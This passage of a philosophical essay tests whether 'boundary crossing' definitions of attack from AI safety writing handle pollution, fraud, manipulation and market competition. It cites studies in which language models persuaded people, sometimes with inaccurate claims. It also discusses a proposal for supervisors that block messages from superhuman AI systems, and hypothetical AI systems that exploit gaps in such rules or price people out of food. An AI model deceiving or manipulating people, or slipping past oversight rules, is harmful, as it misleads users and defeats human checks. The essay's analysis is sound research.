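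Another of Coase's examples shows that knowing the direction of a crossing may do little to settle a dispute. A confectioner's machinery shook the premises of the doctor next door. (Rothbard, who discusses the same case, makes him a pharmacist.) The doctor had bought his land in 1865 and had no trouble until he built a consulting room ten years later. In 1879 an English court ruled for the doctor. Nobody disputes the dates or which way the vibrations travelled. Rothbard thinks the confectioner had earned the right to continue by being there first, while Coase asks whether more doctoring is worth having less confectionery.

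Rothbard accuses Coase of claiming to be value-free while using efficiency as an ethical standard. He also doubts that anyone can add up the costs. Suppose smoke from a railway does $100,000 worth of damage to an orchard whose owner loves it so much that he wouldn't accept less than a million dollars for it. If the owner has the right to clean air, he will refuse the railway's offers and the smoke must stop. If the railway has the right to pollute, he probably can't raise enough to pay it to stop, and the smoke continues. Rothbard is correct that it then matters who starts with the right, and we can't settle that by calculating harm unless we first decide whose losses to count and how.

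### Replies to Zwolinski

In *Libertarianism and Pollution* (2014), Zwolinski argues that libertarians' principle forbids wood fires and smoking as well as factories. He finds that none of Nozick, Rothbard and the philosopher Eric Mack entirely escapes this result, though they share the goal of "live and let live".

George H. Smith, in *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*, concedes that pollution is the only credible one of Zwolinski's six objections. He thinks that Rothbard's 1982 article deals with it quite well, and that one unsolved problem is no reason to abandon a theory, since even the sciences have such problems. He also reasonably asks for criteria to distinguish legitimate exceptions from the rest. A political principle may be usable before anyone finds such criteria, but one clear counterexample refutes a definition that is meant to hold without exception.

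*Pollution and Minimizing Aggression* argues that a ban on pollution would itself use force against people who need fires for warmth and cooking, so an absolute principle against aggression would forbid both the pollution and the ban. It concludes that libertarians should minimize aggression, perhaps with one side paying damages, and redefine it as "proactively imposing costs" on others. A strict libertarian would deny the contradiction because force used to stop an aggressor is defence, but would then have to call a family an aggressor for cooking supper over a fire.

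The new definition also has to specify who is being proactive. Suppose a man lights his stove, as he has for years, and the smoke drifts into a house his neighbour has just built. The neighbour can say the man started it by lighting the stove, and the man can say the neighbour started it by building there.

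## Persuasion through the ordinary senses

A lie, unlike smoke, usually harms only someone who understands it. Suppose a man phones a widow, claims to work for her bank, says it is about to fail, and persuades her to move her savings into an account he controls. Her nephew might have phoned earlier to warn her about this trick. Both calls reach her through her ears and affect what she does only through her own thinking, so both score 0 on Critch's measure of infiltration, and neither is an attack under the crossing definition. Extending her boundary to cover her savings doesn't settle whether the scam is an attack, because she moved the money herself, and we would again have to decide whether consent obtained by deception counts.

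Lakin wanted boundaries to cover such cases. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he supposes that a person whose mental boundary is intact isn't being manipulated. This boundary would have to divide the things people see and hear, separating what comes from the swindler from what comes from the nephew.

If we counted every change of mind as a crossing, teaching an unwilling child would be an attack. We could easily make this change in Critch's formula by moving the ears and eyes from P, the perceptions, to V, the inside. A coin that decides whether somebody speaks to a woman would then score 1 bit instead of 0, and so would a coin that decides whether a teacher explains long division to an unwilling child. Asking permission first is often impossible, since nobody can decide whether to hear a piece of news without learning something about it.

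### Damage and operating conditions

Dalrymple's revised definition allows influence through the senses, within limits. He counts a sound as a crossing if it exceeds the operating conditions of the senses or does damage, meaning changes inside a person "that are not well-modelled as mental states", such as a burst eardrum but not a new belief. Certain superstimuli, artificial stimuli more powerful than those people normally meet, would exceed the operating conditions.

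Dalrymple was answering a reader's list of cases. He says that speech that merely distracts somebody probably crosses no boundary, and that giving a person free food she would have bought anyway probably doesn't either, so long as she has the usual control over whether to accept it. In another case, a trader offers her a bad deal, knowing she will take it because of an advertisement she has just seen. Dalrymple says this is definitely not a violation, because the trader exploits a tendency that nobody has corrupted. If the trader also showed her the advertisement, his answer is "maybe".

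By this reasoning, the swindler does not attack the widow either, because he exploits her existing habit of trusting people who say they are from the bank. We could say that he corrupted her judgment by lying, but then "corrupted" would have to include changes made through ordinary hearing, and we would need to know which of those count.

The damage test also doesn't depend on whether the words are true. Suppose a hoaxer tells a man that his daughter has died, and the shock gives him a heart attack. A heart attack isn't a mental state, so the words did damage and the hoaxer crossed the man's boundary. A police officer who truthfully brought the same news could cause the same heart attack, and would then have crossed his boundary too. If the man has healthy arteries and only grieves until his daughter comes home, the hoaxer hasn't crossed his boundary.

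Lakin answered the question about distraction differently. He would usually tell the distracted person to become less distractible, because other people's boundaries are hard to know and somebody who lets others declare their own boundaries can "get mugged too easily". He made an exception for an air horn in the ear, where self-defence isn't enough and society agrees to blame whoever blew it. He added that he was coming to think that piercing is not necessarily objective. Critch, however, was attracted to boundaries because independent observers could find them and agree on them.

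### Manipulation that is already common

Under Dalrymple's test, an advertisement does not cross a person's boundary if a model of typical human interactions describes well how it changes the way people make decisions. He acknowledged the difficulty, remarking that the precedented patterns in advertising "are already pretty bad". A model fitted to people who have always been manipulated will predict how they respond to manipulation, just as a model fitted to the town with lead pipes predicts poor concentration.

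Plenty of manipulation is ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that a man called Irving could use to get Tonya to do what he wants, including nagging her, sulking, and making her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Several of the tactics are common enough to have names, such as "guilt trip", "peer pressure" and "gaslighting". A good model of family life would predict how people respond to a guilt trip, so a definition that relies on such a model wouldn't count Irving's tactics as attacks.

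The word "precedented" also causes false positives. Suppose someone invents a way of teaching children to read in a week. The new method might count as a crossing because no model of typical lessons would predict its results. Yet a teacher who frightened children into learning their letters would not be crossing a boundary, because teachers have done that for centuries.

If the model is refitted every year, a new form of manipulation counts as a crossing only until enough people have used it. Freezing the model at an earlier date prevents this, but the choice of date matters a great deal. One person might pick 1950 because she thinks people argued more fairly then. Another might reject that date, even if they agree about everything that happened that year, because cigarette advertising was already everywhere.

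Dalrymple asked for additional criteria against psychological harm and suggested two, one of which is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all. Isolated AI supervisors of roughly human ability would inspect each action such a system proposed and reject any they could meaningfully interpret as a message. The supervisors wouldn't have to judge whether a message was harmful, but they would block a warning about a gas leak as well as a swindle. The ban also applies only to machines, so it doesn't help determine which human speech is an attack. A reader replied that such a ban was probably not feasible, since advertisers have a direct incentive to break it.

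Dalrymple also suggested a criterion for deception devised by a writer called Mariven, but warned that applying it requires modelling human mental states as beliefs about the world. He did not think this model was entirely accurate scientifically.

### A rule against lying

A rule against deception could handle the widow's case, even with a rough model of beliefs. It might count a statement as an attack if the speaker believes it to be false, makes it to obtain something, and succeeds only because the listener doesn't know the truth. These are questions of fact, apart from the law and custom that determine what belonged to her. The rule would count the swindler's call as an attack but not the nephew's, which makes it a good repair for plain fraud.

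But this rule counts a market trader as an attacker for selling a customer good apples by pretending to support her football team, just as the earlier clause counted the surgeon who hid which church he belonged to. The rule also doesn't cover a salesman who ruins a customer by telling her only carefully selected truths, or a spiteful colleague who wrecks a marriage with a false story and gains nothing by it. If we drop the requirement that the liar obtain something, the rule covers the colleague, but it also covers friends who lie to a man about his surprise party. If we excuse the friends because they did no harm, we again have to decide what counts as harm.

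Rules for good reasoning don't identify the lie either. Critch points out that beliefs, unlike preferences, have well-understood rules for how they should change, such as Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Suppose the widow thinks there is one chance in a hundred that her bank is failing. She thinks a failing bank would ring her with probability one half, and that if the bank were sound, a call like this would come with probability one in a thousand. After the call, the probability that the bank is failing should be

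(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

She follows the theorem exactly and loses her savings. An observer who looked only for faulty updating would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the evidence the swindler gave her.

### Changing what somebody wants

Some influence changes preferences rather than beliefs. Critch describes letting someone else change one's preferences as a way of opening a boundary that leaves a person very vulnerable. He asks when this is good and when it is bad, and whether the question even makes sense. If preferences had rules like those for beliefs, people could ask an AI system to respect those rules. But he sees no way to get them except by asking people which rules they prefer, and the answers would depend on the preferences in question.

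He wants the boundary to stay partly open. People pick up tastes and moral judgments from those around them, often without much thought, and he considers this useful because people who want the same things cooperate more easily. He compares them to cells in an embryo, which open channels to one another and together build a body. He thinks we might learn something about when people should be open to influence by understanding when the cells open and close these channels.

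The comparison may help engineers, but it doesn't answer his question. Biologists can check whether an embryo's cells have built a working body, but there is no agreed equivalent test for a society that changes its members' tastes. Shared preferences can't be the standard, since a cult also makes its members want the same things and may make them cooperate very well.

### Routes into the mind

Legal scholars and philosophers have tried to distinguish persuasion from intrusion without reference to AI. In the best-known legal proposal, Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued in 2014 that the law should recognize a right to mental self-determination. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, quote their complaint that cutting somebody's hair may be a crime while deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't.

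*Why Means Matter* defends a distinction very like Critch's. Indirect interventions are stimuli that people perceive through their external senses, and direct interventions reach the mind by some other route. The paper argues that people can usually resist what they perceive, whereas a drug bypasses their resistance. It concludes that the law should prohibit direct interventions without consent, with few exceptions, and presume that indirect ones are permissible, especially when they are exercises of free speech.

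An example from Douglas and Forsberg suggests that it matters how an influence reaches someone. Someone can make you retch by telling you a disgusting story or by spiking your drink. Your body reacts in the same way, but only the drink infringes your right to bodily integrity. Douglas and Forsberg doubt that a persuasive argument infringes the listener's mental integrity, even if it changes a great deal in his mind and he never agreed to hear it. They leave open which other means of influence infringe mental integrity.

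Since the line concerns only the route, an observer can apply it without judging how well anybody reasoned. But anyone who applies it must presume that the swindler's call is permissible, as with any speech. Bublitz and Merkel also don't keep strictly to the route. Their examples of interference include a covertly operated brain electrode and a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite stimulant, but also an online store's subliminal images, which arrive through the eyes. A clause about influences that people can't notice would cover the images, and experiments can test whether somebody can notice an image. The clause still wouldn't cover the swindler's call, because the widow heard it clearly.

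In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2016), a seminar talk, the philosopher Neil Levy defends a parity principle, which holds that the means of changing a mind are morally irrelevant and only the effect on the person matters. A direct intervention may be harmless, and he thinks indirect ones currently threaten people's autonomy far more often and more deeply. Years of contempt from a stepfather, for instance, can surely do more damage to a boy's control over his own thoughts than a single tablet. Levy concludes that whether an intervention is direct or indirect isn't even a useful rule of thumb for judging it.

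He is right that how an influence reaches a mind doesn't tell us how much damage it does. But his principle helps to identify attacks only if we can tell which effects on a mind are bad. A young woman reads a few books, joins a strict religious order and gives up most of her decisions to its head. Her brother and her best friend may know every thought that led her there and still disagree about whether she has lost her autonomy or exercised it.

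The mind's boundary is also in some doubt. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects one version of Levy's principle, which assumes that minds literally extend into props such as notebooks. If they do, secretly changing an address in a forgetful man's notebook directly alters his mind and might count as a crossing, although telling him the same wrong address would not.

### Influence that gets round reason

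Another approach is to judge an influence by how it works once it reaches a person. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* argues that people have a right to form their attitudes in the light of reasons, and that it is fully permissible to influence someone's thinking only by trying to engage her rational faculties. This forbids secret drugs and subliminal messages, as well as advertisements and nudges that give no reasons.

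In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas defends a narrower right against some influences that alter people's minds through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. These include drugs, subliminal images and conditioning, such as that produced by loot boxes in computer games, which give players random prizes. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short post about the book, he writes that some familiar forms of online influence also wrong us. Douglas, unlike Dalrymple, therefore doesn't accept an influence's being common as an excuse for it.

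Douglas thinks the seriousness of an interference depends partly on how important the altered mental state was, and a state can be important simply because the person considers it important. He is unsure whether later effects make the wrong greater, as when somebody slips a mood-lifting drug into your coffee and, now less gloomy, you develop a passion for model trains.

The swindler is a problem for accounts of this kind because he needs the widow to reason well. His lie would fail if she couldn't see that a failing bank is a reason to move her money. Similarly, in an example philosophers use, a candidate puts biblical phrases in his speeches and relies on religious voters to infer that he is one of them. A defender could reply that a lie gives only an apparent reason, but the nephew also gives only an apparent reason if he passes on a false rumour in good faith.

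For factual beliefs, the standard of good reasoning may be only a standard of evidence, which people who disagree about fairness can apply in the same way. It is harder to find such a standard for desires. Suppose an army recruiter truthfully tells a nineteen-year-old about medals and parades, and he enlists for glory. Someone who admires glory will say the recruiter gave him a reason, while someone who thinks the desire for glory is vain will say the recruiter exploited a weakness. To decide whether the recruiter engaged his reason or bypassed it, we would first have to decide whether glory is worth wanting.

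*Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects what it calls the most influential account of manipulation, which treats it as trickery. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. This covers the swindler, who wants the widow to believe something he knows is false. It also avoids a value judgment, because an observer only needs to find out what the swindler thinks people ought to believe, which is a fact about him.

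A drawback of Noggle's account is that a sincere fanatic can't be a manipulator. A preacher who terrifies small children with descriptions of hell, and thinks they should be terrified, isn't trying to make them violate any norm he accepts. Werner (2024) argues in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that Noggle's account must depend on whether such ideals are valid. But if we judge the preacher by correct ideals instead of his own, we have to say how frightened children ought to be.

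The trickery account also leaves out Irving's nagging, which may wear Tonya down without deceiving her. Noggle has since developed the Mistake Account (listed under that name in Michigan Publishing's *Forthcoming Articles & Letters*, 2026), on which a manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake. This covers Irving too, because giving in to nagging against one's better judgment is a mistake. If Tonya still thinks she is doing the wrong thing, she is mistaken by her own standard, but if Irving has also changed her mind, someone else has to judge whether she was mistaken.

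### Persuasion by conversational AI

Most of these arguments rely on imagined cases, but researchers have begun to measure how far conversation alone can change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. Most of the models had instructions to argue for a particular side. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

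In the average condition, participants ended 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group did. The researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. For one model, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The information didn't have to be accurate to persuade. A version of GPT-4o released in March 2025 made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to supply facts and evidence, and 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling another model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. This is a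 problem for a rule against lying, because a system that makes many plausible claims may mislead people without anyone, including its operator, having chosen to deceive them.

The same research programme also compared AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people or AI systems argued for a policy by text message, while the control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

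| Persuader | Selection or preparation | Shift compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 crowd workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| Coached debaters | 43 of them, after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
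| AI | Average over the first two experiments | 13.9 points |

Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Both used ordinary written conversation, so the infiltration was 0 in each case, and it would still have been 0 if the money had gone to a swindler.

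Listeners did not reliably notice falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This association doesn't prove that replacing true claims with false ones would leave the effect unchanged, but the absence of complaints is still poor evidence that nobody was misled.

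If a defender of the definition counted any sufficiently large change of mind as a crossing, correcting somebody's mistake would qualify as an attack more readily than many successful deceptions. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested an AI that argued people out of conspiracy theories they believed. When the AI supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade, belief still fell by 11.6 points, with no detectable loss of effect. Openly warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect either, and belief fell by 9.1 points.

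*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used the same kind of conversation to argue for and against conspiracy theories. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to a model that argued one side. They later told the deceived participants about the deception, and a second conversation corrected the false claims. The researchers could identify the conversations that needed correcting because they knew what the models had said and whether it was true. They could not have identified them from the channel or the amount of influence.

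When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2026 experiments on policy again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Participants had also volunteered for paid studies, and people may not sit through long political conversations otherwise. But brief persuasion is enough for a swindler, who needs the widow to believe him only until she has moved the money.

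Dalrymple's test gives odd results here. A closed model fitted to conversations between people would underestimate how far a fast AI shifts opinions, so the AI might exceed the operating conditions even if everything it wrote was true. If the AI were slowed to human speed, it would be as persuasive as a good debater and could pass the test while writing falsehoods. The fast AI would also pass if the model were fitted to enough conversations with chatbots.

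## Market competition and loss without a crossing

A better and cheaper bakery opens across the street from a woman's bakery and takes her customers. Within a year she has lost her shop and most of her savings. Nobody has touched her or her goods, and everything that reached her came through her ordinary senses, as when she saw her shop empty and read letters from the bank. Under the crossing definition, the new baker has not attacked her, and hardly anyone would say that he had.

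The definition gets this case right because it doesn't depend on how much she lost, but some changes made to handle other cases would make it get this one wrong. If aggression means "proactively imposing costs" on others, as one reply to Zwolinski proposed for pollution, the new baker is an aggressor, because he chose to open and she lost her livelihood as a result. A threshold of harm doesn't cause this problem if it only excuses small crossings, but the new baker would count as an attacker if serious harm were enough by itself to make an act an attack.

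### Bob and Steve

Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI system, describes a case that seems to call for such a repair in a comment under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. Bob wants to hurt Steve and knows him well. He creates minds that Steve would care about, makes them suffer, and ensures that Steve never finds out. A version without created minds would have Bob kill Steve's estranged brother abroad while Steve goes on believing that his brother is well. Steve's next state is the same whatever Bob does, so infiltration is 0 and, by the prediction-error test, Bob does not cross Steve's boundary.

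This is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Bob crosses the brother's boundary, so the definition counts him as an attacker and only fails to count Steve as a second victim. Many people would say only that Bob attacked the brother out of hatred for Steve. For a case with no other victim, suppose Steve and his late wife once carved their initials in a sea cliff that nobody owns, and Bob chisels them off because Steve treasures them. Under the definition, this is not an attack. Some people would call it an attack on Steve, and others would call it merely spiteful.

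Another commenter suggested that a person's membrane extends over "the things I care about, and things that affect my survival". Under this definition, Bob crosses the boundary in every version of the story. But the woman cares about her bakery and lives off it, so the new baker crosses her boundary too. He cares about his own shop, so she also crosses his boundary whenever she wins a customer back. Cederborg later rejected a boundary that covers everything a person cares about, because different people care about the same things in incompatible ways.

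A participant in the same discussion proposed treating groups as agents. Two friends who work well together would have a membrane, and so would a family, a company or a neighbourhood. On this view, Bob damages the family's membrane by killing the brother. But the woman and her regular customers also formed a group of sorts, and the new bakery has dissolved it. The participant allowed that a group can break up without this being a failure for its members, but here the customers are happy with the change and the woman isn't, so somebody would have to decide whose view of the break-up counts.

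Cederborg doubts that patches of this kind would protect Steve from a clever AI system that wanted to hurt him, because it could find gaps that no human had thought of. He would rather build a system that doesn't want to hurt Steve. This is an objection to relying on boundaries for safety, however well they are defined. A definition of attack could be correct even if a determined attacker found ways to do harm that fell outside it.

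### Extending the boundary to property

Lakin's post suggests a narrower extension, to physical property, so that the woman's boundary would include her shop, her ovens and her flour. The new baker touches none of these, so he still has not attacked her, while a thief or an arsonist would have. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who coined the term "market harm", gives a similar example. You have a cupboardful of lace to sell tomorrow, and this afternoon I invent a machine that makes lace cheaply. Your lace loses much of its value, but Thomson thinks it plain that I have infringed no right of yours.

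The extension doesn't help with Bob, since Steve owns neither his brother nor the cliff. It also makes the verdict on the new baker depend on what the law allows people to own. Suppose the town had sold the woman the exclusive right to bake bread there. The new baker would then be taking something that belonged to her, although he did the same things as before. Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, points out that when societies decide the rules of their markets, they also decide who stands to be harmed by other people's transactions.

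A clause about property has to refer to *legitimate* property, not property as the law defines it. Many legal systems once treated human beings as property, and under the legal definition a person who helped a slave to escape would have attacked the slave's owner. Anyone can look up a licence without making a value judgment, but even someone who knew every statute and title deed would have to make one to decide which property is legitimate.

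It is also unclear whether the researchers' own theory covers property. Critch counts a fence as a boundary. But *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone* warns that crossing a boundary in the everyday sense, a social requirement that somebody enforces, does not imply crossing a membrane, and a property line is mostly such a requirement.

### The club in the field

Libertarians have the same trouble defining aggression. In *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, Zwolinski describes a man, A, walking across an empty field when another man, B, jumps out of the bushes and clubs him on the head. Zwolinski argues that, on the libertarian view, whether B is the aggressor depends on who owns the field. If B owns it and A was crossing without permission, A was the aggressor. He concludes that "aggression" in this theory means the violation of property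 rights, and that talk of violence is at best superfluous.

A libertarian could answer that an owner may use only as much force as it takes to remove a trespasser, so B is wrong to use his club even on his own land. That makes the example less shocking, but whether A was trespassing still depends on who owns the field.

The crossing definition gives a better answer if the boundary is the skin, because B then attacks A whoever owns the field. If the boundary also includes property, A attacks B just by walking on B's land. B still attacks A, and the definition doesn't settle which of them was in the wrong.

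A moralized definition of aggression, one that refers to rights, can handle nearly every case in this debate, but only by assuming the answers. Under such a definition, the surgeon and the new baker don't count as aggressors because neither violates anyone's rights. Someone who says that taxation is wrong because it is aggression, and that it is aggression because it takes what people have a right to keep, has argued in a circle. Zwolinski (2016), in *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle*, similarly argues that libertarians who define aggression this way are really defending property rights and not a ban on aggression. A moralized definition would not help the boundaries researchers either, because they would have to give their machine a list of everyone's rights before it could recognize an attack.

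The philosopher Billy Christmas defends the libertarian non-aggression principle. He grants that it depends on a theory of property and that its defenders have sometimes failed to explain the connection. He argues that property rights and non-aggression can both rest on a single commitment to non-interference, which would explain how they are connected.

If this works, it answers the charge that libertarians have two principles and admit to only one. It helps the crossing definition only if an observer can recognize interference without first knowing who has a right to what. Suppose interference means physically disrupting what somebody is doing. Then a walker in an empty field interferes with nobody, so B is the aggressor even on his own land. The new baker is innocent because the woman can still bake. But a family that moves into somebody's empty holiday cottage doesn't disrupt anything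 either, and libertarians want the owner's right to hold all year.

If we widen interference to include wrecking people's plans, the definition protects the cottage owner, who plans to come back in June. But it also counts the new baker as interfering with the woman, who planned to live by selling bread. To protect the owner's plan and not hers, we have to say which plans other people must respect, and that seems hard to do without a theory of property.

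### Why competition is usually excused

In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill writes that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's loss and disappointment. Society nevertheless gives the losers no right to immunity from "this kind of suffering", he argues, because it is better for mankind in general that people pursue their aims undeterred by it. Society should step in only when the winner has used means that would harm the general interest if permitted, "namely, fraud or treachery, and force".

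Mill's harm principle lets the state coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Many readers think Mill exempts competition from it, but Saunders (2023), in *JS Mill and market harms*, argues that he doesn't. On this reading, the state could legitimately interfere with markets to prevent losses from competition, but it is usually better policy not to. The text gives this reading some support, since Mill later calls trade "a social act" in the same chapter. If Saunders is right, Mill's case for leaving the new baker alone is about what the state should do, and is compatible with the baker having harmed the woman.

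Economists excuse competition on other grounds. They call an effect on somebody outside a transaction an externality, and Endörfer gives the standard formula for it:

∂wᵢ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, yⱼ) / ∂yⱼ ≠ 0

Here wᵢ is how well person i fares, the x's are activities that i controls, and yⱼ is an activity that somebody else, j, controls. An externality exists if a change in what j does changes how i fares. Endörfer illustrates this with two cases, both of which fit the formula. In the first, a drug company dumps toxic waste in a river, and villagers downstream suffer liver damage. In the second, a company selling cheap, good pears sets up beside Ann, who sells apples at a weekly market, and she loses her only income.

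Economists distinguish the two losses by how they arise. The villagers suffer a non-pecuniary externality, which reaches them outside the market. Ann suffers a pecuniary one, which works through prices. Economists care about the distinction because of efficiency. Here, they call an outcome efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

Suppose the woman sold 100 loaves a day at £3 each, and each cost her £2.50 to make. The new baker charges £2. She loses a daily profit of

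100 × (£3 − £2.50) = £50

while customers who buy the same number of loaves save

100 × (£3 − £2) = £100

She would pay at most £50 a day to bring the old price back, and the customers would want at least £100 a day to accept it, so no bargain could leave both sides better off. Suppose the drug company saves £1,000 a day by dumping its waste, and the villagers would pay £5,000 a day to be rid of it. If they paid the company £2,000 a day to dispose of the waste properly, everyone would gain. The dumping is therefore inefficient, unlike the fall in the price of bread.

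The woman's loss may still be important, because efficiency in this sense doesn't depend on how her loss compares with her customers' gain. The old price was also efficient if nobody could yet bake more cheaply. Pollution can be efficient too. If dumping saved the company £10,000 a day, the villagers could not persuade it to stop by offering their £5,000, so poisoning the river would be efficient in the same sense as selling the cheaper bread.

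The crossing definition does better with the poisoned river. Whatever the company saves, toxic water enters the villagers' bodies without passing through their perception, while a price affects people only through what they learn and decide. The definition draws roughly the same line as economists do between effects that work through prices and effects that don't, without relying on their argument for it. The two lines differ in some cases. A hideous warehouse that drives diners away from the restaurant opposite does its damage outside the price system, but an ugly view doesn't cross anyone's boundary.

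### Losses through prices that kill

Philosophers have recently begun to question whether losses caused by price changes deserve their exemption. Kogelmann and Carroll note in *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities* (2024) that the subject had received little attention before Endörfer and Hayden Wilkinson each wrote a paper on it, and that both find such losses morally problematic in some sense.

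Endörfer argues that efficiency can't justify the exemption. If it did, he says, the state could act only in very specific circumstances even against ordinary non-market harms. He also finds inadequate the argument that people who trade have implicitly consented to competition, though he claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. The crossing definition doesn't need that argument, because Ann's consent matters only if something has crossed her boundary.

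*Market harms and market benefits* (Wilkinson 2022) discusses the 1943 Bengal famine. Hoarding, panic buying, speculation and inflation raised the price of rice until the poor could not afford it, and about three million people died. By Wilkinson's account, Bengal harvested its largest rice crop to date that year. He thinks philosophers have excused market harms by using unrepresentative examples such as Thomson's lace. In that example, the stakes are low, the inventor gains about as much as the lacemaker loses, and the lacemaker would happily have done the same to the inventor. In Bengal, the poor had no comparable way to hurt the buyers who outbid them.

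Small purchases can have large effects, because a change in price affects every other buyer. If a farmer sells 1,000 apples a day at $1 each, and ten extra sales lead her to charge two cents more, that $10 of spending makes her customers pay about $20 more a day in total. Wilkinson estimates that each additional $10 spent on wheat moves between $5 and $67 from the poor to the rich, while $10 spent on quinoa moves at least $13.90 from its consumers, who are typically richer, to its farmers, who are typically poorer. He concludes that people who are nearly indifferent between foods like wheat and foods like quinoa must avoid the first kind, because buying it hurts the poor.

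Even if he is right, buying a bag of flour is not an attack on anyone. Most panic buyers in Bengal presumably feared hunger themselves, and it would be a mistake to call them attackers even if some of them acted wrongly. Bengal is therefore not a counterexample to the definition, because a harm can be terrible and wrongful without being an attack. But a machine constrained only by a rule against attacks could price a whole province out of food by trading. A commenter on Lakin's post had a similar worry about an AI system whose actions made food unaffordable as a distant consequence.

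### Ducks and barbers

Some competitors harm a rival by means other than selling a better product. In *Keeble v Hickeringhall*, the plaintiff made good money from a decoy pond, which attracted wild ducks for him to catch. The defendant fired six guns on one occasion and four on another to frighten the ducks away. He argued that he had not trespassed, because he stood on his own land, and pointed out that nobody owns wild ducks. According to *When was 8th November in the second year of the Queen* (Blackman, 2013), Chief Justice Holt decided for Keeble in 1707, after lawyers had argued the case several times.

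Holt compared the pond to a school. Anyone may open a second school nearby and draw pupils away from the first, and the first schoolmaster then suffers a loss but no legal wrong. But the newcomer "must not shoot guns at the scholars" to frighten them away from the first school. The schoolmaster's loss may be the same in both cases, so Holt was distinguishing them by the means used.

Extending the boundary to property does little to help Keeble's case, since he did not own the ducks. The definition also fails to count some attacks on the schoolchildren. Someone who shoots at children to scare them has surely attacked them, even if every shot misses. But the gunfire then affects them through their hearing, much as good teaching does, and crosses nobody's boundary unless it is loud enough to damage their ears.

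A list of forbidden means, such as gunfire, threats and lies, would fix this problem, and anyone could apply the list once it was written. Mill's "fraud or treachery, and force" is such a list, but he chose its items by asking what the general interest could permit. New cases would raise that question again. The new baker might hire away the woman's only trained assistant, or persuade her landlord not to renew her lease. People who knew exactly what he had done could still disagree about whether to add it to the list.

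*Tuttle v. Buck* (1909) was a dispute about motive in which the means were ordinary. Edward Tuttle was a barber. The Minnesota Supreme Court summarized his complaint as alleging that Cassius Buck, a rich and influential banker, had maliciously set up a barber shop, hired a barber to run it and used his influence to draw Tuttle's customers away, with no legitimate purpose of his own.

Justice Elliott, who wrote the opinion, accepted that winning customers with lower prices is generally fair. But he said that a man commits "a wanton wrong" if he opens a business regardless of loss, solely to ruin a competitor, and means to close it once he has succeeded. Elliott thought that calling this competition was "a perversion of terms", and that morally it might be no better than highway robbery. English judges had taken the opposite view. Elliott quotes Lord Halsbury's remark that if an act was lawful,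 a man had a right to do it, "however ill the motive might be". Halsbury could therefore have agreed with Elliott about Buck's motives and still disagreed about whether Buck had wronged Tuttle.

A defender of the crossing definition could borrow Elliott's idea without his moral language by also counting an act as an attack if the person would not have done it except to harm the victim. Whether the person would have done it anyway is a factual question, though a hard one to answer. Under this added clause, Bob is an attacker, and so is Buck if Tuttle was right about him. The new baker is not, because he would have opened his shop even if the woman had never existed.

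But a violinist might practise for a year solely to take the leading position in an orchestra from a colleague she hates, and win it at a blind audition. The clause makes her audition an attack, which is absurd. Elliott's further conditions, both matters of fact, would clear her, since she doesn't play at a loss or intend to resign once her colleague has gone. They might also clear Buck. Elliott thought Tuttle's complaint insufficient because it never alleged that Buck was running the barber shop at a loss or planned to close it afterwards. Without its adjectives, he wrote, the complaint described an everyday business transaction. Most of his colleagues disagreed and allowed the claim.

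## Withholding, withdrawal and blockade

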